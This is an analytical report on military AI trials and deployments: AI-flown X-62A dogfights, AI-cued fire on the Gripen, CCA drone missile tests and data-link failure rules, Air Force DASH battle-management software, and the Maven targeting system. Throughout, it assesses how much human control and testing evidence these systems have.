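AlphaDogfight was a low-risk first step in Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme DARPA began in 2019 to develop air combat AI that pilots would trust. DARPA chose dogfighting because pilots must master its basic manoeuvres before moving on to more complicated missions.

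In December 2022 the programme moved to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force had modified so that software could fly it. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that four organisations flew their agents against simulated opponents, with a safety pilot on board. The aircraft behaved somewhat differently from the simulations, as the team had expected, but there were no major problems.

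The agents first fought crewed F-16s in autumn 2023. In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) describes how the team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, which would put them 1.1 seconds apart if that was their closing speed.

The safety pilots could disconnect the agent at any time, much as an F-16 pilot can override Auto-GCAS, but never had to do so during the dogfights. At the closest distances, they would hardly have had time to disconnect it, so safety depended on the agent following its rules and on the other pilot.

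Many of those rules were added to what the agents had learned in simulation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the simulations had not included limits to stop the agent from overloading the airframe, so engineers added them before the live flights. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the team also trained and tested the agents on avoiding the ground and other aircraft, following combat training rules, staying within the zones where weapons were permitted and keeping the line of fire clear.

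The team relied on training and testing because there was not yet a method of formal verification, or mathematical proof that a program cannot break a given rule, for this kind of AI. Auto-GCAS is easier to check because it always performs the same basic recovery, whereas a learned agent can combine manoeuvres in ways its developers never considered. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School tested further safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users.

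The Air Force has not disclosed who won the 2023 dogfights. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, told reporters that the outcome was classified but said the AI had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation. The public evidence is therefore much stronger on safety than on fighting ability. It is encouraging that no human pilot took over from the AI, but the testers chose the starting positions and increased the difficulty gradually, and an agent can fly safely while making poor tactical decisions.

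Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that officials declined to say whether the work might lead to fighters without pilots. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, said the team had to solve the problem of dogfighting so that it could start testing autonomous AI in the air.

More recent flights have tested other parts of combat. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI* reports that in early 2026 an agent flew the X-62A through manoeuvres to evade missiles. The British test pilots in Hicks and Ross's interviews had wanted only a prompt for this task.

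Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in April an agent used live infrared sensor data to intercept another aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) counts 27 intercepts in eight flights, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* identifies the target as a crewed T-38 jet. The agent faced a problem that the software in AlphaDogfight did not, because a sensor can lose its target or measure its position wrongly. But the testers already knew what the target was, so the agent did not have to tell an enemy from a friend.

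### Whether pilots trusted the agent

DARPA wanted pilots to manage the wider battle while an AI agent handled the dogfight, which would require them to stop watching it closely. Test pilots flew in L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their physiological responses, which researchers used as clues to whether the pilots trusted the AI. The Test Pilot School held another trust exercise in simulators in January 2023 and planned to continue in the X-62A later that year. DARPA's announcement of this work gave no results.

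Physical responses are hard to interpret because a pilot's heart may beat faster from distrust, a hard turn or the work of managing the battle. Riley's model also separated trust from workload. A more useful test would record how often pilots took over when the agent was about to make a mistake and how often they did so when it was flying well. A pilot who never took over would seem to trust the agent completely, but might have failed to notice its errors.

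General Mark Kelly, a former head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, warned that pilots would resist uncrewed partners they did not completely trust. Test pilots came to trust Auto-GCAS partly by watching it work hundreds of times, but few squadron pilots have had that chance with an AI agent.

### An agent that cues the shot

Sweden has tested an agent in combat *beyond visual range*, where pilots fire missiles at aircraft they can detect only with sensors. Saab (2025) announced three flights in which Centaur, an agent from the defence company Helsing, controlled Saab's Gripen E fighter. Centaur flew the aircraft through complex manoeuvres and cued the pilot to fire. A safety pilot could take back control.

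The flights took place over the Baltic Sea between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Breaking Defense reports that in the third, Centaur faced a crewed Gripen D and tracked it with the Gripen E's own sensors. The team varied the speeds, angles and starting positions to test how well the agent adapted, according to Airframer. The weapons were simulated, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*.

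Public accounts differ on the last step. According to Saab's announcement, Centaur cued the pilot, while Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* reports that it "issued fire commands". If a pilot had to act on the cue, as Saab's wording implies, manoeuvre was automated but weapons release was not. Weapons release would also have been automated if the command went straight to a missile.

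In the Gripen, the agent worked out when to shoot and the pilot then decided whether to do it. This was nearly the reverse of the AFTI/F-16, in which the pilot consented first and the computer then timed the release.

The pilot's decision still depended heavily on the agent, which had chosen the approach and when to give the cue. The pilot therefore had to judge an answer without having worked on the problem, as Grisoni and Howells had warned. Beyond visual range, the pilot also cannot check by eye. An independent report from another aircraft would help more than a second look at the same sensor data. The Gripen flights did not test this kind of check because everyone involved knew who the opponent was.

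### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) have no cockpit, so people can influence them only by giving instructions before take-off or over a data link. The first two types are Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury and General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance. They might carry missiles for a crewed fighter, scout ahead of it or jam enemy radars.

Both types received approval for production in June 2026. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that the Air Force wants at least 500 by 2032. Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) adds that officials say each costs about a third as much as an F-35A, or roughly $28 million. A YFQ-42A had crashed in the California desert that spring, and the Air Force grounded the type for a month.

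The U.S. Air Force states in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that a CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release one. In the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees major weapons programmes, says the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

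These statements are compatible if an operator chooses one target and the aircraft then performs the steps needed to hit it, which would be action by consent. But an operator could also set the parameters to cover any unidentified aircraft in a certain area during the next ten minutes. The aircraft would then choose the target, much as an Aegis ship does in Auto-Special mode, though a person would have authorised the attack in a broad sense. A promise that humans will decide on every release is much stronger if it means they approve every target.

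The first missile test fits the narrow meaning. The Air Force announced on 15 July 2026 that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. An Anduril executive told Breaking Defense that the company's software received a target track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage it, and the aircraft fired. The operator therefore authorised an attack on a particular track. The executive did not say how much the operator could see or whether anyone could have cancelled the order.

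The test was also limited because the target was digital, though this is sensible for a first shot. It established that an operator's order could lead to a launch from beyond the line of sight, but it could not establish how well the operator or the software would recognise a friendly aircraft. D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*, reports that earlier flights had carried inert missiles and that the team had then checked the data link between aircraft and weapon.

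In November, the YFQ-42A fired its first AIM-120 from an internal weapons bay over the China Lake range in California, its first shot with that missile, according to D'Urso (2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*). This target was also digital, according to Stassis (2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

Other countries have fired at physical targets. In December 2025 the Royal Australian Air Force used a Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat to hit a fighter-class target drone with an AIM-120. Turkey's Kızılelma has also shot down an aerial target with a radar-guided missile. These were harder tests of the aircraft and missile than firing at a digital target. But hitting a known target is weak evidence of how well people could prevent an attack on the wrong target.

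### Control from another cockpit

In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the pilot gave the drone high-level tactical orders, including simulated combat tasks, and that its software carried them out. Crewed fighters had flown beside both types of CCA that summer but had not controlled them.

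General Atomics had tried a similar arrangement with its older MQ-20 drone. The company's *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* describes an F-22 sending the drone orders to manoeuvre, change waypoints, patrol an area and engage airborne threats. Broader orders leave more decisions to the software. It only has to work out how to reach a new waypoint, but when ordered to engage a threat, it may also choose the approach and firing position and decide when it is ready to launch.

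The Air Force has announced separate tests of live shots and of control from an F-22. In July an operator assigned the target for a real missile, and in October a fighter pilot supervised simulated combat. The hardest version of the job would combine these tasks, with a pilot flying, following the wider battle and checking a target before authorising a live shot. The October test also involved only one drone, so it gives little evidence about whether a pilot could supervise several.

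Official assurances about who will hold authority over the aircraft are statements of policy. Evidence of how that authority works in practice would include which targets operators rejected, how long they took, and whether their cancellations reached the aircraft in time. The Air Force has released very few such details, and its chief of staff, General Kenneth Wilsbach, cited operational security when he declined to say more about the July shot.

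### When the data link fails

In its July announcement, the Air Force says that an operator keeps command and control of a CCA "at all times", but does not say what happens when the link between them fails. An enemy is likely to jam that link. The drone could then fly home, wait for the link to return or continue the mission, and designers have to decide in advance whether it may fire in any of these cases.

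The answer may depend on when the link fails.

| When the link fails | If the drone may not act without a link | If the drone may act on earlier authority |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone approves a target | It holds fire and leaves or waits | It attacks anything that meets preset conditions |
| After approval but before launch | It cancels the attack | It attacks the approved target if it can still track it |
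| After launch | It stops guiding the missile | It keeps sending the missile target data |

In the first row, which is the clearest, the drone must hold fire because only a person may select a target and nobody can communicate with the drone. A force that allows an attack in this case has given target selection to the software, and the US directive's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on whether software selects the target.

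In the second row, a person has approved a target, but the approval becomes less reliable with time. If the drone also loses track of a target aircraft flying at 250 metres a second, after ten seconds the aircraft could be anywhere within 2.5 kilometres of its last position, an area of about 20 square kilometres. After a minute, the radius grows to 15 kilometres and the area to about 700 square kilometres. The drone might then find a different aircraft and treat it as the approved one.

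Designers could reduce this risk by making each approval expire after a short time, or as soon as the drone's sensors lost the target. Continuous tracking would justify a longer limit, but it would not help if the operator had approved the wrong aircraft or if new information had arrived after the link failed.

After a drone launches a missile, it may not be safer for the drone to stop sending target data. An AIM-120 can receive this data from the launching aircraft before its own radar takes over. Without it, the missile might search in the wrong place and find something else, as Hawley believes a Patriot missile did when it hit an F/A-18 in 2003. A reliable way to destroy the missile by command would be better, but it would require a working link to the missile and a reason to believe that the target was wrong.

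An enemy could also exploit whichever rule a force chose. If drones that lost contact always went home, the enemy could remove them from the battle by jamming alone. If they attacked when preset conditions were met, jamming could cause them to fire near friendly aircraft. Hicks and Ross's test pilots had raised the same concern about automatic defences.

### How much autonomy the mission needs

Jamming is the strongest military reason for giving these aircraft more autonomy. It can cut a drone's link to its operator, so a drone that depends on constant instructions would be least useful near well-defended targets, where commanders would most like to risk an uncrewed aircraft instead of a crewed one. But a drone can navigate, avoid missiles and return home without permission to choose new targets, so jamming justifies autonomous flight more readily than autonomous weapons release.

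Automation's faster reactions also matter more in some tasks than in others. In the X-62A's closest passes, a pilot who took a second to approve each turn would have been too slow. There is usually more time at long range. If two aircraft are closing at 600 metres a second, they come three kilometres closer while a pilot takes five seconds to check a target, which is 5% of the distance if the launch is planned at 60 kilometres. That delay could still matter when both sides have similar missiles, since whoever fires first can force the other to turn away, but it is much less serious than losing control of a turn in a dogfight.

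The third argument is that one pilot could direct several drones. This would be impossible if the pilot had to fly each one, and difficult if each often needed permission to fire. Suppose a pilot can spare 20 seconds a minute and needs 10 seconds to check a target properly, which allows two checks a minute. If four drones each send one request a minute, half must wait, or the pilot must approve them less carefully. Under a veto arrangement, the drones would fire on the two unchecked targets.

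More autonomy reduces the number of requests, but Cummings and Mitchell's estimates indicated that it does not reduce the pilot's need to understand what the drones are doing. A fighter pilot must also stay alive. Someone in a command aircraft or on the ground may be better placed to approve firing, because they have more time and other sources of information, but this again depends on a data link.

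The most serious objection to letting software select targets is that it may misidentify them. An agent that wins every dogfight could still attack the wrong aircraft. Over Iraq in 2003 and near USS Gettysburg in 2024, the hard part was recognising friendly aircraft when identification equipment failed. No publicly described test of an AI pilot has required an agent to make that judgement under similar conditions.

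The tests are also too few to rule out rare errors. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, statisticians can be 95% confident that its error rate is below roughly:

3 ÷ *n*

Even if all 27 intercepts by the X-62A had been free of error, the true error rate could be as high as 11%. Establishing a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 faultless trials. Establishing a rate below one in 20,000, roughly how often Patriot shot down friendly aircraft per sortie in 2003, would take about 60,000. The trials would also need to resemble combat, and an enemy will look for situations the testers left out.

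The agents in ACE learned from what Hefron described as "billions" of simulated runs. But if the simulator models a sensor or a friendly aircraft's behaviour incorrectly, every run repeats the mistake. The X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights and could load a new agent from a laptop beside the aircraft, or sometimes after take-off. This allowed engineers to fix problems quickly, but a flight test of one version of an agent is weaker evidence about later versions.

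### Treating the agent like a trained dog

Pilots may have to work with agents whose reasoning nobody can fully follow. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes treating such systems somewhat as military handlers treat combat dogs. A handler doesn't know exactly why a dog behaves as it does, but has trained with it long enough to sense when it may misbehave. Wood argues that this familiarity matters more than an explanation of the system's inner workings.

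The proposal would change training most. Handlers would be present while developers trained the agent, see its mistakes and try to trick it into making more. They would learn that it might fail in unfamiliar surroundings. After a mission, they would help diagnose faults and decide how engineers retrained it. Wood criticises the usual practice of bringing in operators only once the software is finished, a criticism Hawley also made of Patriot.

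Test pilots on the X-62A had some of this experience. They switched between agents in flight to evaluate them, and students at the Test Pilot School helped design the tests. Wood's approach would extend this experience to the people who would use an agent in war. Manzey and colleagues' results on experiencing an aid's failures give some support to this part of the proposal.

Wood also distinguishes between kinds of trust. A system may be capable and reliable at hitting vehicles but take no account of nearby civilians. Another may attack less often because it holds fire when a target is unclear, and could be more trustworthy for that reason. A handler would learn mainly about an agent's capability from its dogfight record, and very little about its restraint.

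The analogy has limits, and Wood acknowledges several of them. A fault in shared software can spread to many aircraft at once, unlike a mistake by one frightened dog. Jamming and corrupted training data have no close equivalent in dogs. Soldiers can also become too attached to machines. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. One suggested remedy is for handlers to bond with the program and regard the aircraft carrying it as replaceable.

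That remedy depends on the agent's behaviour staying familiar to the pilot. Unlike a dog, an agent can change overnight with a software update, and three companies are competing to supply software for the first CCAs. A pilot's instinct for one version could be wrong for the next. Handlers would need time with each important update, which would slow the rapid changes developers value. Nobody has yet tested whether pilots trained as handlers predict an agent's mistakes better than pilots who receive an ordinary briefing and the same number of flying hours.

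Wood wants handlers to be responsible for what their systems do and to refuse an attack that would be unlawful or too dangerous. This would make it clear whose job it is to stop a doubtful strike, but it would be fair only if the handler had the information and authority to stop it. A pilot who approved a target that the software had misidentified might have no way to discover the error, and a pilot whose data link had failed could not call the aircraft back.

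## Air Force trials of AI for battle management

A fighter pilot who directs several drones may have too little time to check every target. An air battle manager, who works at a screen on the ground or in a command aircraft, could check some of them. Battle managers match targets with aircraft and weapons, work out the timing and arrange support. Destroying one target may take weapons on two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft and a data link. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Captain Steven Mohan, a battle manager, called finding them all "a very slow process". Battle managers lack the authority to order some actions, such as a cyberattack. For these, they prepare *courses of action*, or worked-out plans, and a commander chooses one.

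The US Air Force wants software to do much of this preparation. In 2022 it developed a model that divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* describes how a battle manager decides whether an object should become a target, then which weapon system suits it, then what else the attack requires. In 2025 the Air Force tested software for these three decisions, one at a time, in simulated battles in Las Vegas. It called the trials DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming.

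### April 2025: what to do about an object

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) is the official account of the first trial. Four companies and a military team wrote software that recommended which actions, such as attack, rescue or resupply, were possible, permissible and desirable. American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software.

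The Air Force reported that average decision time fell by a factor of seven. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate. It produced less than one and a half times as many valid solutions per problem, so much of the gain came from responding to more problems.

The battle managers always did the unaided run first, so they had more practice by the time they used the software. Boeing's testers avoided this in their 1998 helicopter trial by varying the order of the runs. Practice alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster, but it could explain part of the improvement.

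### July 2025: matching weapons to targets

Six companies and a military team took part in the second trial. For each target, their software had to choose the best available weapon system, including Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers and cyber capabilities that Air Force crews rarely use. Developers watched the crews work unaided, then revised their tools during 45-minute simulations, often sitting beside the battle managers.

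The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than crews working without it. In one hour, the tools from two of the companies each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems. Accuracy was on par with human performance, and it says one adjustment to a tool's algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

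The last figure is an estimate of what a corrected tool would have achieved, and a correction that removes known mistakes may work less well on new problems. "On a par with humans" is also hard to interpret without the human error rate, especially because the crews were choosing among unfamiliar weapons.

Officials also gave different figures for the speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the Air Force team behind the trial, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on the team, said people took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action and the software took about eight seconds to produce ten. By Claude's figures, the software was 120 times faster per set of plans and 400 times faster per plan. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) used the figure of 400. None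 of these figures includes the time a person needs to check the plans.

Claude added that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In an example he gave in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. A reviewer who had not checked the weather could easily miss this, because the plan would look sensible. He said two weeks of development had left too little time to build in all the checks.

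### September 2025: building whole plans

In the third trial, seven teams built software to generate complete courses of action for American, Canadian and British operators. Some problems were familiar, such as an airstrike or moving aircraft from a damaged base. Others were more obscure, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel.

| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Time to generate courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
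| Share judged viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

These figures come from *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), which also quotes Ohlund as saying that the machines were "up to 90% faster" and that the team observed no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output). The operators still made the final choice. One of them, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools more, describing some of their plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point.

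Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The Air Force had deliberately put the operators under stress and outside their normal training. One had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators were also using unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, unlike Maven, the targeting system US forces already use in war.

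### Linking the tools in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force held a larger trial called MASH, in which software for all three decisions worked in sequence. Six companies and a military team again supplied the tools, and Space Force personnel joined the crews. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that each simulation combined three tools from different makers. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said the team could now complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier.

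That is about ten minutes a task. The crew used the time saved to take on more tasks rather than to check each one for longer. Sochia considered the options accurate, but Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was continuing. The published accounts give no error rate.

Errors can accumulate when one tool's output becomes the next tool's input. If three tools are each right 90% of the time and nobody corrects their mistakes, only 73% of the final plans will be free of error (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If each is right 97% of the time, 91% will be. A good result from a trial of one decision is therefore weaker evidence about the whole process than it seems.

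According to Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, the crews acted as "expert evaluators" who looked for faults in the software's reasoning. They used the same interface whichever company's software was running. This makes the tools easier to learn, but if the interface does not identify the tool, operators cannot learn which one tends to leave out a factor such as the weather.

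In *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, Edwards (2026) reported in September on a later DASH trial. A Space Force member led the crew, and the scenarios included mid-battle changes to the rules of engagement. The military owned the software that connected the competing tools, which meets one of Wei and Shu's demands. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes software that measured the crews' runs with and without the tools in real time, but gives no results. Ohlund said the trials were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which will make it harder to score a plan as valid or invalid.

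### How fair the comparison was

The Air Force itself judged the plans in the third trial. Its published accounts do not explain how it defined "viable and tactically valid", how many judges it used or whether they knew which plans came from machines. Judges who expected the software to do well might have rated its plans more generously.

Even independent experts can disagree about plans. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026) tested AI models on mission analysis, the step in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a course of action. Four qualified planners graded the same answers against pass-or-fail requirements, and their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such disagreement makes small differences in validity unreliable, but it is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 48% to 97% unless the judges favoured one side.

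People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents, but the makers of the best tool had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for their software. The people had to remember what they had read while working under pressure. A fairer test would give the human crew a searchable version of the same data. If their score then rose sharply, much of the software's advantage would have come from organising information, which is useful but does not require a machine to write the plan.

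The published results also compare the best of several tools with typical human performance. The other tools' scores would help a buyer more, because nobody can be sure which tool will do best on the next problem.

A commander needs only one good plan, so the share of all plans that are workable can be misleading. If a crew produces three plans and each has an independent 48% chance of being workable, at least one will be workable 86% of the time. Plans from the same crew probably share mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. Reporting how often each crew's chosen plan was workable would still be more informative.

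The first two trials compared people alone with people using software, while the third trial's headline figures compare human plans with machine plans. None of the published figures compares people alone, software alone and people using software on the same problems, so they cannot show whether human review improves or worsens the software's plans.

Review could considerably improve the output of a weak tool. Suppose a reviewer passes 95% of valid options and half of the invalid ones. If 70% of a tool's options were valid, review would raise that share to about 82%. If 97% were valid, review would raise it only to about 98%. The reviewer would also reject some good options, but that matters little when the software can supply others. In missile defence, however, wrongly rejecting a true alarm can let an attacker through.

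The benchmark results suggest that a reviewer who only looks for false statements will miss many faults, since about six in ten failures were omissions. The best of twenty models got 62% of the 1,257 items right across ten fictional crises. The models met 58% of the requirements whose answers were stated in a single document, but only 33% of those they had to infer. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested general models rather than tools built for a narrow task, and did not test human staffs, so their results do not contradict the Air Force's.

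### Six thousand options in an hour

The vendors who produced 6,000 solutions for 20 problems supplied about 300 for each. Software can reach such numbers by combining choices. Five possible actions, ten weapons for each action and three supporting plans for each weapon make 150 options for a single target. If a commander spends 30 seconds reading each of the 6,000, the total is:

6,000 × 30 seconds = 180,000 seconds = 50 hours

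| Options displayed for each problem | Share of the 300 | Time to read them for all 20 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100% | 50 hours |
| 10 | 3.3% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 6 | 2% | 1 hour |
| 3 | 1% | 30 minutes |
| 1 | 0.3% | 10 minutes |

A commander who has an hour can therefore read six options per problem, and the ranking software selects which six. This may do little harm if most of the other 294 are minor variations. It matters more if the software has ranked a different kind of plan too low to be read, because the commander may never learn that it existed. Even a commander who can refuse every option shown may still have only a small part in the choice.

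The ranking depends on how the designers weigh one outcome against another. Schubert, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*, provide a clear example from the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Their program positions up to 16 platoons to stop an advancing enemy. Leaving out a term that is the same for every plan, its score is:

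score = 1.1 × enemy strength remaining + 0.2 × own strength lost

Lower scores are better, and a strength of 1 represents a full armoured battalion. The table applies the formula to two invented plans, first with the designers' weight for own losses and then with half that weight.

| Plan | Enemy strength remaining | Own strength lost | Score with weight 0.2 | Score with weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
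| A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.065 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.082 | 0.052 |

Plan A ranks first with the original weight and plan B with the lower one, although B loses three times as much of the commander's own force. How many soldiers to risk to stop a few more enemy vehicles is a commander's decision, but here a programmer makes it in advance by setting the weight, much as the developers of AI dogfighters did when they set the penalty for a collision. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* warns against relying too heavily on such numbers and cites the American use of body counts to measure progress in Vietnam.

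### How designers shorten the list

One response is to display fewer but more varied options. A program by Schubert and colleagues groups similar plans and displays the best plan from each of the ten best groups. They argue that if a system displays only its best plan, the commander can only accept or reject it, and some commanders might then ignore the system altogether. Displaying the ten highest-scoring plans may not help, because they may be nearly identical.

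With seven platoons, the program sorted its plans into 51 groups, only two of which contained a winning plan, so a commander could see how little room there was for error. But the simulation ignored terrain and weather and assumed that the enemy would keep to fixed routes. Every group shares those assumptions, so all of them could be wrong despite their variety. Schubert and colleagues left open how commanders would interact with the system.

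Other designs give reasons for their rankings. In the second DASH trial, the software ranked weapons by the commander's intent and often explained the order, which gave battle managers more confidence. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes running each plan through a simulated wargame, then displaying its chance of success, likely damage and the phases in which it gains or loses an advantage. This would let a commander question a particular step. However, the laboratory studies of bias found that explanations can also increase trust in a wrong answer.

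The Air Force has promised to keep a person as the final decision-maker. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund uses "human-on-the-loop" for an arrangement in which the computer makes, prioritises and sequences all the recommendations and the person makes "some final decisions". If nothing happens until the person approves, this is still a human in the loop in the usual military sense. But Ohlund's term reflects a real change, because the person no longer helps create the options.

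Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, preferred to keep the software's tasks narrow. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Cropsey argued that operators would then have a good idea of what the answer should look like and could catch mistakes. This conflicts with one of the tools' main attractions, their ability to suggest options an operator would not have considered. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in the second trial, welcomed suggestions to use satellites instead of a crewed reconnaissance aircraft, but admitted to lacking the training to make full use of other services' systems. An operator without that training could approve a satellite plan without being able to tell whether it would work. A space specialist could properly check that part of the plan, but this would use up some of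 the time the software had saved.

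## AI target selection in recent wars

The Maven Smart System is already in wartime use, unlike the tools in the Air Force's trials. It helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Israeli forces had earlier used two systems, Lavender and the Gospel, to propose targets in Gaza. Both countries' armed forces say such software only advises and people make the decisions.

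### From sensor to strike

Planners choose *deliberate* targets, such as a naval base, in advance. *Dynamic* targets, such as a missile launcher that has just driven out of a tunnel, appear during operations. Both kinds go through roughly the same steps. The Washington research institute CSIS, Defense One, and Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) all describe software in use at most of these steps.

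| Step | What people do | What software now does |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Direct satellites, drones and radio receivers | Merges their data on one map |
| Detection | Look for objects of interest | Labels objects in images for an analyst to confirm |
| Nomination | Identify an object and propose it as a target | Cross-references databases, then suggests and ranks targets |
| Legal review | Judge whether the law and the rules allow an attack | Has no publicly described role in the judgement |
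| Weapon choice | Pick an aircraft or missile | Ranks what is available by distance, time and fuel |
| Approval and strike | Order the attack and carry it out | Passes on the order |
| Assessment | Judge the damage | Reviews damage reports and produces new target lists |

Detecting an object and nominating it as a target require different kinds of evidence. An analyst can confirm from an image that a vehicle is present, but needs other intelligence to determine whether its passengers are enemy fighters. Mistaking them for fighters can lead to their deaths.

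*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 raid by US special forces on the Syrian compound of the Islamic State's leader. While most surveillance was focused on the compound, Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat. He told NPR that the three were farm labourers driving home from an olive press, a claim the US military rejected. If Barakat's account is correct, people misidentified the occupants of a vehicle that the software had correctly detected.

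### What Maven does and who uses it

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video for possible targets. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. Palantir's Maven Smart System now draws on many other sources. Central Command's version used 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS.

In the Pentagon's demonstrations, image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target. The user selects the target, compares the aircraft and weapons that could reach it, orders the strike and watches the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this process used to take eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand. Because the user can order the strike from the same screen, that step is closer to action by consent than to advice.

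In late 2024 Palantir added Claude, a large language model from Anthropic, to its software. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of targets by type and rank them by importance, while the New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The difference may be small in practice if officers start with the items the software puts first. The Pentagon has moved to replace Claude after a dispute over limits on its use.

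Officials and researchers have published several figures for Maven's speed. Breaking Defense (2025) reported some from Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who headed the agency responsible for Maven's image analysis.

| Claim | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people matched a targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff | Assessment quoted by CSIS | US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, compared with the 2003 invasion of Iraq |
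| Image recognition made targeting ten times faster, and language models five times faster again | Unnamed official in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, cited by CSIS | Not specified |
| Time from detection to attack fell from hours to minutes | Whitworth, in Breaking Defense | One targeting cell in one exercise |
| Units should make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets | Whitworth, in Breaking Defense | An Army goal |
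| More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | CSIS | First day of the Iran war |
| More than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day | White House, reported by Klare | Iran war to early April |

The staffing comparison is the most striking, but it counts only the people in the targeting cell, not those who write the software and maintain the intelligence databases. It also compares an exercise with a war. CSIS also says Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but none of these figures comes with an error rate.

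According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. The software has probably improved since. The figures measure how well it recognises objects in images, so they don't capture errors about what a correctly recognised building is used for.

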